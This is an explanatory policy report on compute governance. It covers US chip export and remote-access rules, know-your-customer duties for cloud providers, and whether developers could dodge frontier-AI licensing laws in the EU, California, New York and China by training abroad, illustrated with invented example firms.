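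The exporter must also verify that neither the cloud company nor its customers will transfer model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named on the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a company such as Moonshot from publishing a model it had trained on rented H200s in China. BIS may check the exporter's statements by any method it considers appropriate, but it would have great difficulty detecting that someone in China had copied model weights. Few H200s have gone to China under the rule, so these conditions have been little tested in practice.

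In May 2025, BIS published a list of warning signs for companies that sell advanced chips, along with its statement on military uses. One is a customer with no record of buying such chips before October 2022, when the main export controls began. Another is a data centre that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run the chips it ordered. Both signs are better at revealing smuggling than remote use, because a data centre that rents all its chips to Alibaba needs as much power and cooling as any other. The list is only advice, but a seller who ignores an obvious warning sign will find it hard to claim later that it didn't know.

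The remote access rule of November 2026 has the widest geographic reach, because it applies to data centres in any foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The location of a customer's headquarters decides whether the provider needs a licence, but the provider must also look into who owns or controls the customer. A Singaporean start-up with a 10% Chinese shareholder is probably not a restricted customer, but the provider is supposed to find out about the shareholder and be able to explain its conclusion.

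Morrison Foerster's wording suggests that the size limit, 12 million TPP or about 760 H100s, covers all restricted customers at a site combined. If so, the operator of a data centre with 5,000 H100s has to identify every Chinese customer, however small, to work out the total. Only a provider with fewer than about 760 H100s in total, counting linked sites, can be sure of staying under the limit without checking anyone. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider keeping the machines that serve restricted customers separate from the rest, which would also make the total easier to work out.

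The November rule doesn't appear to require routine reports on customers who stay within the limit. BIS learns about a data centre's Chinese customers mainly when someone applies for a licence. It therefore gets a list of everyone who will rent an H200 in China, but may not hear about a Chinese company that rents 200 of the faster Blackwell chips in Johor. Nvidia may know more, because it reportedly demands neoclouds' customer lists.

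| Measure | Who checks | Whom | Above what size | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks proposed in January 2024 (never in force) | American providers and their foreign resellers | Foreign customers, and owners of 25% or more | No minimum | Commerce Department gets a yearly certificate; records stay with the provider |
| Training reports proposed in January 2024 (never in force) | American providers and their foreign resellers | Foreigners training large models | Left for later | Commerce Department |
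| Warning signs of May 2025 (advice) | Companies that sell advanced chips | Their buyers | No minimum | Nobody, as a routine |
| H200 rule of January 2026 | Exporter, using information from the Chinese buyer | Remote users in, or with parents in, eight places | No minimum | BIS, with the licence application |
| Remote access rule of November 2026 | Exporters and foreign data centres | Customers and their direct or indirect owners | Licence above 12 million TPP | BIS, when a licence is needed |

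### Europe, Britain and India

Neither the European Union nor Britain appears to have an equivalent. The EU's AI Act places its duties for large general-purpose models on the developer, who must notify the European Commission when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The Act does not require the company that rented out the chips to report its customer. European and British providers must obey sanctions law, so they need a way to recognise people and companies on sanctions lists. Moonshot or Alibaba would pass such a check unless it was on a list.

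In April 2022, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, ordered data centres and cloud providers to record customers' verified names and addresses, their ownership, the dates of hire and the purpose of hiring the service. Providers must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The order is about cybersecurity and has no special provision for AI, but it covers more of what a regulator of AI training would want to know than any American rule does. However, customers state their own purpose, and almost anyone renting AI chips could truthfully answer "machine learning".

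The four South-East Asian countries where much of the renting takes place impose no comparable duty, although Malaysia is considering one for data centre operators.

### What a provider can see

To bill a customer, a provider has to know who signed the contract, who pays, and how many chips the customer has reserved and for how long. It can also measure how much electricity the machines use and how much data enters and leaves the building.

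A provider can use these records to estimate roughly how large a training run was. A customer that rented 32,500 H100s for 90 days could have done at most about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, if every chip ran at peak speed throughout. At 40% of peak speed the total is about 10^26, and at the 21% that Beam's developers achieved, about 5 × 10^25. The provider can therefore tell from the invoice that the run was very large, but not whether it passed a threshold of 10^26. Power readings or the chips' built-in activity counters would narrow the range.

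Heim and colleagues argue that the provider can usually also tell whether a customer is training a model or serving users, because the two use the chips and network differently. In training, thousands of chips work in step for weeks at nearly constant power. They exchange large amounts of data with each other but send little outside except an occasional saved copy of the model. A cluster that answers users' questions gets busier and quieter with the time of day, and it exchanges a steady flow of small messages with the outside. These patterns are only clues, since a customer can do both on one cluster, and some forms of post-training generate a great deal of text, which looks more like serving users.

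Providers usually cannot see a customer's data, the model or its purpose. Customers encrypt their files, and contracts generally forbid providers from looking at them. Without these protections, few companies would train a valuable model on a rival's cloud. Even the customer's code would reveal little about the model's purpose, because the same model can serve many purposes. Providers also cannot judge how dangerous a model is from the amount of computing alone, because a customer can download a powerful open-weight model and adapt it to a harmful use with a small fraction of the computing used to make it.

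Some providers see less than this. A customer that leases a whole cluster may run all the software itself, so the provider can see little besides power use and network traffic. A colocation landlord may not even know how many chips its tenant has installed. In South-East Asia, where most capacity is colocation, a duty on the building's owner would often fall on the company that knows least. The November rule partly avoids this because it also covers the operator and anyone else who puts the chips to a new use.

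### Where checks fail, and what might help

Intermediaries are the most obvious weakness. A provider checks its own customer, and if that customer is a reseller, the company using the chips may be one or two contracts further away. The Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 worked for a company that had registered a local subsidiary at the data centre's request. A provider that checked only the name on the contract would have found a Malaysian company, but asking who owned it would have revealed the Chinese parent if the customer answered honestly.

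The 2024 proposal would have made American cloud providers responsible for their resellers. Every foreign reseller would have needed its own identification procedures, and the provider would have had to give the Commerce Department a copy within ten days of a request. A provider that learned a reseller was not carrying out its checks would have had 30 days to end the relationship. This is a good model for reseller chains that begin with an American cloud company. The November rule covers indirect access through chains of any nationality, but BIS largely leaves the data centre to work out who the final user is.

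Ownership can be hard to establish even when there is no reseller. Company registers in some countries do not list the real owners, and one company can control another through loans, contracts or family ties without owning 25% of it. Large banks employ specialist staff for this work and still make mistakes, so it's unrealistic to expect a neocloud with 40 employees to do better. Governments could help by opening their ownership records to providers, or by checking large customers themselves and publishing the results. Publishing the results would also save fifty providers from each investigating the same company.

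Another difficulty is how much a provider has to know before it breaks the law. It must not deliberately avoid the facts, but if it asks reasonable questions and gets false answers, it has a good defence. Providers therefore have a reason to collect signed statements but little reason to investigate further. i2Coalition, an industry group, asked in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own certificates when deciding whether to report a training run. Certificates are easy to collect, and lying on one can expose a customer to penalties if it has staff or assets within reach of an American court, but they provide the least protection against the customers the rule is meant to catch.

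The same uncertainty can make companies too cautious, which may be why some chip sellers reportedly refuse neoclouds with any Chinese customers. BIS could reduce both problems by publishing a list of checks that a provider can complete and rely on. It considered something similar in 2024, when it asked for comments on "safe harbor" activities and proposed exempting providers that followed good security practices.

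A customer can also look small by dividing work among several providers, since each provider sees only its own share. This matters more for experiments and serving users, which a developer can easily spread across providers, than for a large training run, which works best on one site. No provider can solve this alone, so in practice a government office or an industry body with a register of large customers would have to combine reports from all of them and match the names.

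Such a register and the data providers collected for it would both be privacy risks. Cloud customers include journalists, law firms and companies with secret products, and a list of who rents how much computing would interest both spies and competitors. ITIF objected to the 2024 proposal partly for this reason. EU data protection law also gives European customers rights that can conflict with an American demand for their details. In response to earlier comments of this kind, the Commerce Department said that the information either was not protected or fell under an exemption.

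A high threshold would greatly reduce the privacy problem for training reports. The world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would make up only about 600 clusters of 32,500 each, and many of the chips belong to companies that use them for their own work. A duty to report customers of that size would affect a few dozen developers, most of them well known. The identity checks in the 2024 proposal, by contrast, had no threshold, because their original purpose was to catch hackers, who need very little computing power. Someone abroad renting a single server for a hobby website would have had to prove who they were.

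Egan and Heim's threshold therefore fits AI better than the older plan. But developers learn to do more with less computing, so a threshold in FLOP has to fall over time to keep catching models of a given capability. A lower threshold covers more customers, so the government would have to choose between missing capable models and checking a growing number of ordinary businesses.

The cost also depends on the provider's size. A company like Microsoft already has staff who screen customers, while a new neocloud would have to hire them and spread the expense over fewer customers. Most commenters on the government's first plans in 2021 expected regulation to be a burden. The 2024 proposal would have let small American resellers adopt the procedures of the large provider whose services they sold, an inexpensive solution that could work equally well for resellers abroad. BIS's estimates for the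 H200 rule give little idea of the real cost, because the 29.7 minutes they allot to the paperwork for a licence application can hardly include investigating who owns each remote user.

Some proposals would also reduce the need to trust the provider or the customer. Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights being trained. An inspector could later use the fingerprints to check that the developer's record of the training run was genuine. In principle, this would show what the chips had been used for without giving the inspector free access to the model. It would require changes to the chips' built-in software and an inspector whom both sides accepted, and no cloud provider is known to offer it. For the next few years, customer checks will probably depend on contracts, invoices and ownership records.

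In most ordinary cases, these are enough to establish whether a customer is Chinese, as the November rule requires. They would also let a provider report that a large training run was taking place, but no federal rule requires that because the 2024 proposal stalled. Alder, the invented developer from Norland, could rent 32,500 H100s in Virginia for 90 days under its own name. The provider would know Alder's address, its bank and the approximate size of the run, but would have no general duty to tell the American government or Norland's.

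## Could a developer in a country that licenses frontier AI train abroad instead?

A developer in a licensing country could train abroad, and American export rules would hinder it less than they now hinder Chinese companies. Whether it would avoid the licensing rule depends on what the rule covers. If the rule covers domestic data centres, renting abroad is enough to avoid it. If it covers the developer, it still applies abroad, so the developer would have to break the law without being caught. If it covers sale or use, the developer can train anywhere, but the rule applies once it offers the model at home.

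As of December 2026, developers have few licensing rules to avoid by training abroad. None of the main laws in the European Union or the United States requires official permission to train a frontier model. China's rules come closest to a licence, but they cover offering a model to the public, not training it.

### Three ways to write a licence

Suppose Norland's legislators are drafting their licence for training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and they know that Alder can rent 32,500 H100s in Sudland.

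A licence for "training in Norland" is the easiest to enforce, but developers could avoid it by renting computing in Sudland, so it would mainly bind those who didn't mind it much. It could even leave Norland worse off than having no licence, because the training runs that most need watching would take place where its officials can't watch them.

Norland can close the legal gap by requiring its companies to have a licence wherever they train. The requirement should also cover companies that pay someone else to do the training, or Alder could hire a Sudland contractor. Alder might still move its headquarters or act through a foreign subsidiary, though the law can make this harder by treating companies under common control as one company. The bigger weakness is that Norland may never find out about the training run.

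A requirement to get a licence before selling or using a model in Norland applies to foreign developers too, so Alder gains nothing by training in Sudland and its foreign competitors have no advantage over it. A product on sale is also hard to hide. But Alder needs this licence only after it has trained the model. Before it applied, a thief could have copied the weights in Sudland, or Alder could have spent months using the model for its own research.

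A compute threshold also works less well for regulating sales than for regulating training. Alder could keep its large model in Sudland and sell Norland customers a smaller one trained to imitate it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's original bill covered such "distilled" models, but the final version leaves them out.

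### Europe: a rule on the market

Under Article 2, the EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". The place of training makes no difference, so a French company that trains in Malaysia and sells in France has the same duties as one that trains near Paris. An American company that sells in France also has those duties.

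The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities serious enough to pose a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. But it does not need the Commission's approval to train or sell the model, so the Act is not a licensing regime. The Commission can later restrict or withdraw the model, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

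A European company has no duties under these provisions if it keeps its model off the EU market, as the French company would if it trained in Malaysia and sold only in Asia. Internal use is less clear. An explanatory passage in the Act excludes models that a company uses purely for its own processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A bank that used its own model to decide on loans would probably not qualify for this exclusion.

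### California and New York: rules on the developer

California's SB 53 applies to the developer. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition doesn't mention where the training happens. A San Francisco company that trains a frontier model on a rented cluster in Johor is therefore still a frontier developer, as is one that initiates the training by paying a Malaysian contractor to do it.

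A developer also can't stay under the threshold by dividing the work between countries, because it has to add the operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to those of the original run. If it used 0.7 × 10^26 operations in Johor and another 0.5 × 10^26 in California, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 would be over the threshold.

California's SB 53 regulates frontier AI without licensing it. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls the law "very light-touch", and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes its requirements as disclosure and transparency. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model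 by the day of its release.

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have been much closer to a rule on training. According to another analysis for the California State Assembly, developers would have needed a safety protocol before starting a training run and the ability to shut the model down.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about half of one percent of the $192 million it would cost to rent 32,500 H100s for a 90-day frontier run. The penalty provision also applies only to large developers. A start-up with revenue far below $500 million could pay that rent with investors' money, and the state could not fine it under this provision.

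New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses almost the same definitions. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), limits the act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". MultiState notes that California's law has no such territorial limit, and that the limit could help New York defend its law under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts how far one state may burden trade with others.

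The words "in part" matter for offshore training. When a New York company rents chips in Malaysia, its engineers usually stay in New York, where they write the training software, choose the data and decide when to stop the run. The company would struggle to argue that no part of the development took place in the state. If the law said "trained in New York", the company would have a much better case for being exempt. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law as applying to developers who make their models available in New York. That seems too narrow, since the Act lists development and deployment as alternatives.

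The RAISE Act also contains the nearest thing to a licence in American frontier AI law. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) does not allow a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it files a statement and pays a share of the regulator's costs. The statement gives the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but does not have to include where it trains. The section gives the regulator no grounds for rejecting a complete and truthful statement, so the requirement works as a register. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, on top of its unpaid share of the costs.

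### Washington: proposals that could replace both

The United States appears to have no federal law on frontier training in force. The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which covers "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. An American company training in Malaysia easily fits that description, and a foreign company with American customers probably does too.

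The bill would require large developers to register, but it would license only the independent organisations that check the largest developers' safety work. Those organisations would have access to a developer's unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This would help them check training runs abroad, because an auditor in California could read the records of a run in Malaysia.

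The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The order would bind the developer, so it should apply to a run in Johor as well as one in Texas. Breaking it could cost $10 million per violation per day and, if the breach was wilful, lead to criminal charges. Over 90 days, a single violation could cost $900 million, more than the highest estimate for renting the chips. These are the first penalties this large in any of the American texts, but the secretary would have to know about the run before issuing an order.

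The bill had gone no further than committee referral on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it passed, it would also stop states from setting their own duties for frontier developers in the areas it covers. Its sponsors' summary names the California and New York laws as targets. An earlier draft by the same two lead sponsors would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

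US Senate negotiators are considering a power to block the release of models that the government judges unsafe, and developers could challenge such a decision in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on the talks, but no bill text had been published at the time. The power would matter to a company that wanted to sell its model in the United States, but it would do little about a model that stayed inside the company unless the final text also covered internal use.

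### China: a check before release, and perhaps one on exports

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services for "the public within the territory" of China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, a company needs the authorities' acceptance to launch a chatbot for the Chinese public, so these requirements work much like a licence for release. The measures explicitly exclude companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China.

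The Chinese check therefore applies whether a model is trained in Johor or Beijing. Alibaba cannot avoid it by renting computing power in Malaysia, and there are no reports that it has tried.

A newer Chinese proposal could affect the training itself. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not giving foreigners access to them through an app or website. It exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* reports that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

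If a Chinese developer copies unpublished training software or a half-trained model to a Malaysian server, Chinese officials could decide that it has exported a controlled technology. The developer could answer that it has not given the technology to anyone else. If the ministry decided that this was still an export, Chinese companies would need their own government's permission to train abroad, and their position would be much more like Alder's.

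Few other countries have a computing threshold that a developer could try to avoid. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that, among the jurisdictions it covers, only the EU and South Korea combine a definition of the models they regulate with a numerical threshold. Most of the others rely on a written description of the model or on the kind of content it produces.

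### How much carries over from the Chinese cases

In practice, a developer in a country that licenses frontier AI could do almost everything done in the Chinese cases, because renting a foreign cluster and bringing the model home does not depend on the customer being Chinese.

Chinese companies went abroad because they were short of chips, whereas Alder would go to avoid a licence, so the strength of its motive depends on how burdensome the licence is. If Norland approves most applications within a month, few developers will think it worth moving a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer that expects a refusal, or months of delay while its competitors release new models, has a much stronger reason to leave, and these are also the cases in which Norland would most want the licence to work.

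Beijing has defended its companies' work abroad, and there is no sign that the engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 feared their own government. Alder's engineers, by contrast, would be helping to break Norland's law, if it covers the developer, and any of them could report it. In California, SB 53 already bars a frontier developer from punishing employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that it has broken the law. A training run on 32,500 chips involves many people, and keeping all of them quiet for years would be difficult.

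Chinese companies and Norland's unlicensed developers both depend on American chips, but only the Chinese companies face American limits on renting them. Norland could ask the US government to treat its unlicensed developers as restricted customers too, but the US government would have to agree. If the United States were the licensing country, it could attach such conditions to chips on its own authority.

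A developer's need for its home market usually helps the regulator. A Chinese company can train a model in Malaysia and offer it to the public at home once it passes the ordinary Chinese checks, because China does not object to where the training took place. Norland, however, could ban the sale of Alder's model, because Alder would have trained it illegally. A ban is a severe threat to a developer that earns most of its money in a large home market, such as the United States. A developer in a country of five million people may earn 95% of its revenue elsewhere and could survive the ban.

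The last difference is personal risk. Alder's directors live within reach of Norland's courts, whereas an American court has little power over a manager in Shanghai. In principle this is the strongest argument against expecting licensed developers to copy the Chinese companies, but in practice its force depends on the penalty. California and New York provide only for civil penalties against the company, so a director has little to fear from a $1 million fine, which the company would pay.

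### Selling at home, using the model privately, or giving it away

How much Norland can do also depends on what the developer wants the model for. Suppose three companies headquartered in Norland each train a 10^26 FLOP model on a cluster in Sudland without a licence. Alder, as before, sells its model to customers in Norland. Birch is an investment firm that uses its model only for its own research and trading. Cedar is a start-up that publishes its model's weights on a website hosted in Sudland, where anyone can download them.

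**Alder** is the easiest to control. If the licence covers only training in Norland, Alder has broken no rule. Under either of the other versions, the regulator can investigate as soon as Alder starts selling the model. It can try the model, see that it is about as capable as other frontier models, and ask Alder how and where it was trained. If Alder lied, the regulator could prosecute that as a second, simpler offence. Alder would still be offering the model in Norland even if it ran on Sudland servers and customers used it over a network.

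Real laws would mostly cover Alder too. If Norland were in the EU, the AI Act would apply once Alder put the model on the market. If Norland were California, SB 53 would apply from the start of the training run, though the first public document about the model might not appear until its release.

**Birch** never sells anything, so a licence requirement for sales does not apply to it. A licence requirement for "use in Norland" might apply if the law made clear that an employee in Norland who sends questions to a server in Sudland is using the model in Norland. A requirement that developers be licensed clearly applies, but the regulator has no product to test or announcement to read.

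The laws of December 2026 treat Birch differently. It might have no duties under the EU's provisions on general-purpose models. In California, if its revenue were above $500 million, it would have to include internal use in its published safety plan and send the state summaries of the risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. With revenue of $400 million, it would not have to do either, and although it would have to report a serious safety incident, the law provides no fine for failing to do so. New York uses the same $500 million threshold.

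Birch's accounts would show a payment of at least $192 million to a cloud company in Sudland for the cluster, and its auditors, bank and tax office would all see it. None of them normally reports to an AI regulator. Norland could change that cheaply by requiring companies to declare any large purchase of foreign computing power in their annual accounts. The declaration might arrive a year late, but a company hiding such a purchase would have to lie to its auditors as well as to the AI regulator.

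**Cedar** is the hardest case because the regulator has so little time to act. The licence would cover Cedar if it applied to the developer, and could if it applied to the market and counted free downloads. The AI Act does count them, and California's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for copying. But a ban changes very little once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, because Norland cannot get them back. It can still fine Cedar or prosecute its directors, which may deter the next company, and order Norland websites to remove their copies.

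Losing the home market would not worry Cedar much, since it gives the model away. Its investors might worry more, because they presumably hope to sell something later. For a developer like Cedar, the licence has to take effect before release, so in practice the regulator has to learn of the training run during the 90 days it lasts.

### Who would tell the regulator?

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty on cloud companies could reveal a training run abroad if it required them to report large runs. It matters which companies have the duty, because their reports go first to the government that imposed it.

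| Who has the duty | Who receives the report | Who would have to tell Norland | Rentals it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland's cloud companies | Norland's regulator | Nobody, since it already has the report | Anything rented from foreign companies |
| American-owned clouds worldwide | The US government | The US government | Clouds in Sudland with other owners |
| All providers in Sudland | Sudland's government | Sudland's government | Clusters in any third country |

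A duty on Norland's own providers is the simplest to enact but the least useful here. It would reveal a rental from the Sudland branch of a Norland cloud company if the law covered foreign branches and subsidiaries, which it might not, since the American proposal of 2024 left out foreign subsidiaries. Otherwise it would give at most an indirect clue, such as a developer that stops renting at home but keeps hiring engineers.

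A reporting duty on American-owned clouds everywhere would cover much more. King calculates that companies headquartered in the United States hold about 80% of the computing power sold since 2022, though they use a good part of it themselves. Norland would then depend on the US government to pass on the reports. If the United States were the licensing country, it wouldn't need to involve another government, so this version is far more attractive to the US government than to any other.

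A duty on Sudland's providers would cover every cluster in Sudland, whoever owned it. But Sudland earns money from the rentals and has no stake in Norland's licence, so it has little reason to share what it learns. A developer could also choose a different host country.

In Alder's case, the main benefit of any of these reports is that Norland would learn months earlier what it would find out anyway when sales began. The reporting duty on American cloud providers would probably help most, because a company with a valuable closed model has good reason to rent from a large provider with strong security, and many of those are American. Reports from Norland's own providers would help only if Alder used one of their foreign branches.

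A report would be far more useful in Birch's case, because its run might otherwise stay secret for good. But Birch is also the freest to choose a provider with no duty to report, since it needs only one cluster, not a worldwide network to serve customers. Reporting duties on Norland or American companies would expose Birch only if it were careless or didn't mind being found. A duty on all of Sudland's providers would remove that choice within Sudland. Even then, the provider could report only that an investment firm had rented 32,500 H100s for three months, so Norland would have to ask Birch what it had done with them.

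For Cedar, the timing of the report matters most. A yearly summary from any provider would arrive after Cedar had released its weights, but a report at the signing of the lease could give Norland three months to order Cedar to stop. As a start-up that publishes its weights, Cedar has less need for a provider with expensive security and may choose the cheapest neocloud, so a reporting duty in the host country would again be the most likely to cover it. The neocloud's report would then have to reach Norland through Sudland's government within weeks, which is fast for two governments without an existing arrangement.

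Norland should also require developers to report their own foreign runs. This would cost the government almost nothing and would make it an offence not to report a run. The government would then check developers' reports against those from the providers, much as a tax office compares what employees declare with what their employers have reported.

### Why a test for Chinese customers misses everyone else

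The November 2026 rule already obliges data centres around the world to investigate their customers, but it does not give Norland what it needs. The provider's duty ends once it has established that Alder does not belong to China or another country on the American list.

BIS receives no licence application that mentions Alder, however many chips Alder rents. The same is true of a French or Californian developer renting chips in Johor. Nvidia might see Alder's name on a neocloud's customer list, but it has no duty to tell Norland.

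Checking customers' nationality suits an export control, because the United States has already decided which countries' companies it wants to restrict. A licence for frontier training regulates conduct, and a company of any nationality can train a dangerous model. To support such a licence, the check would have to be on the size of every customer's rental, and somebody would have to send the result to the customer's home government.

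Tan describes a similar choice for American cloud controls. Restricting only Chinese customers forces providers to work out who is really Chinese, while excluding all foreign customers would cost a great deal of revenue and annoy other governments. Tan suggests audits above a certain amount of computing power, but only for companies on the American blacklist and their affiliates. Requiring reports on all very large customers would be much less disruptive than excluding any of them, because a customer with a licence would lose only some privacy.

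Reporting to Norland would also take the Sudland provider little extra work. Once it has checked that Alder is not Chinese and sent the company an invoice, it has everything Norland would want in a first report, but it has no legal reason to send one.

### Agreements between home and host

Norland and Sudland could agree to exchange this information, as bank supervisors do. The supervisor in a bank's home country oversees the whole group, including its foreign branches, and the supervisors in the host countries share what they find. An agreement on AI could require each government to notify the other when a company from its territory rents more than a set amount of computing power. It could also let Norland's inspectors visit a Sudland data centre with local officials.

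Existing laws only partly provide for sharing information with foreign regulators. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may pass reports of serious incidents to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign regulators. New York's office may share both incident reports and summaries of internal risks with "other governmental entities", which could plausibly include a foreign government, though the legislators may have had only American ones in mind. Neither law requires a developer to report where it trained, so the states may not have that information to share.

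It is harder to give Sudland a reason to sign. If it attracts business by not asking what customers are doing, it would lose some of that business by signing. It might still agree if its own developers rented in Norland, or if Norland offered something in return, such as investment or technical help. Norland would probably bargain best as part of a group, because Sudland can ignore one small country more easily than the whole EU.

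Norland can achieve some of this without Sudland's government. It could license training abroad on the condition that the developer's rental contract lets Norland's auditors see usage records and visit the site. A provider that wanted the business would have to accept these terms. This would not expose Birch, because it only works for developers that apply for a licence, but honest developers could no longer claim that foreign training is impossible to supervise. It would also let Norland license offshore training rather than ban it.

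Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues proposed a more ambitious solution in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). States would set up an International AI Organization to certify countries, rather than companies or individual models. To be certified, a country would need to regulate AI development on its territory to an agreed international standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified ones, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them. The proposal borrows from the international bodies that regulate aviation and shipping and combat money laundering, which also judge how well states enforce common standards.

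Under this scheme, if Sudland regulated large training runs to the common standard, Alder would gain little by training there. If Sudland refused, its data centres would have trouble buying new chips, and its companies would have trouble selling products made with AI. Norland would not need to hear about each run, because the same standard would apply in both countries. The scheme would thus deal directly with the weakness of a national licence, which is that developers can move their training abroad.

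The ban on imports would be very hard to enforce, since companies now use AI to design, write or manage almost everything they sell, and customs officers cannot tell which model a company used. It would also miss two of the three invented developers. Birch exports nothing that anyone could recognise as a product of its model, and Cedar's weights cross borders without passing through customs. The chip controls are more practical because few companies make the best chips, but that gives the United States and a few allies most of the power. Other countries could reasonably suspect that the certificates would serve American trade policy.

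Countries also don't always enforce their laws. The body that oversees money-laundering rules has found that governments can pass every law on its list and then prosecute hardly anyone. Sudland might be certified and have an excellent statute, but too few inspectors to enforce it. If a country with many data centres failed its review, the other countries would face heavy pressure to certify it anyway, because their own companies would be renting there.

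The proposal also assumes that major powers can agree on a standard. In 2026 the EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, the US has no federal frontier AI law, and China regulates what the public can use rather than what companies train. A smaller group of countries could start without full agreement by reporting the largest rentals to each other. If the United States were a member, it could make those reports a condition of its chip exports, much as BIS already requires lists of remote users for H200 sales to China.
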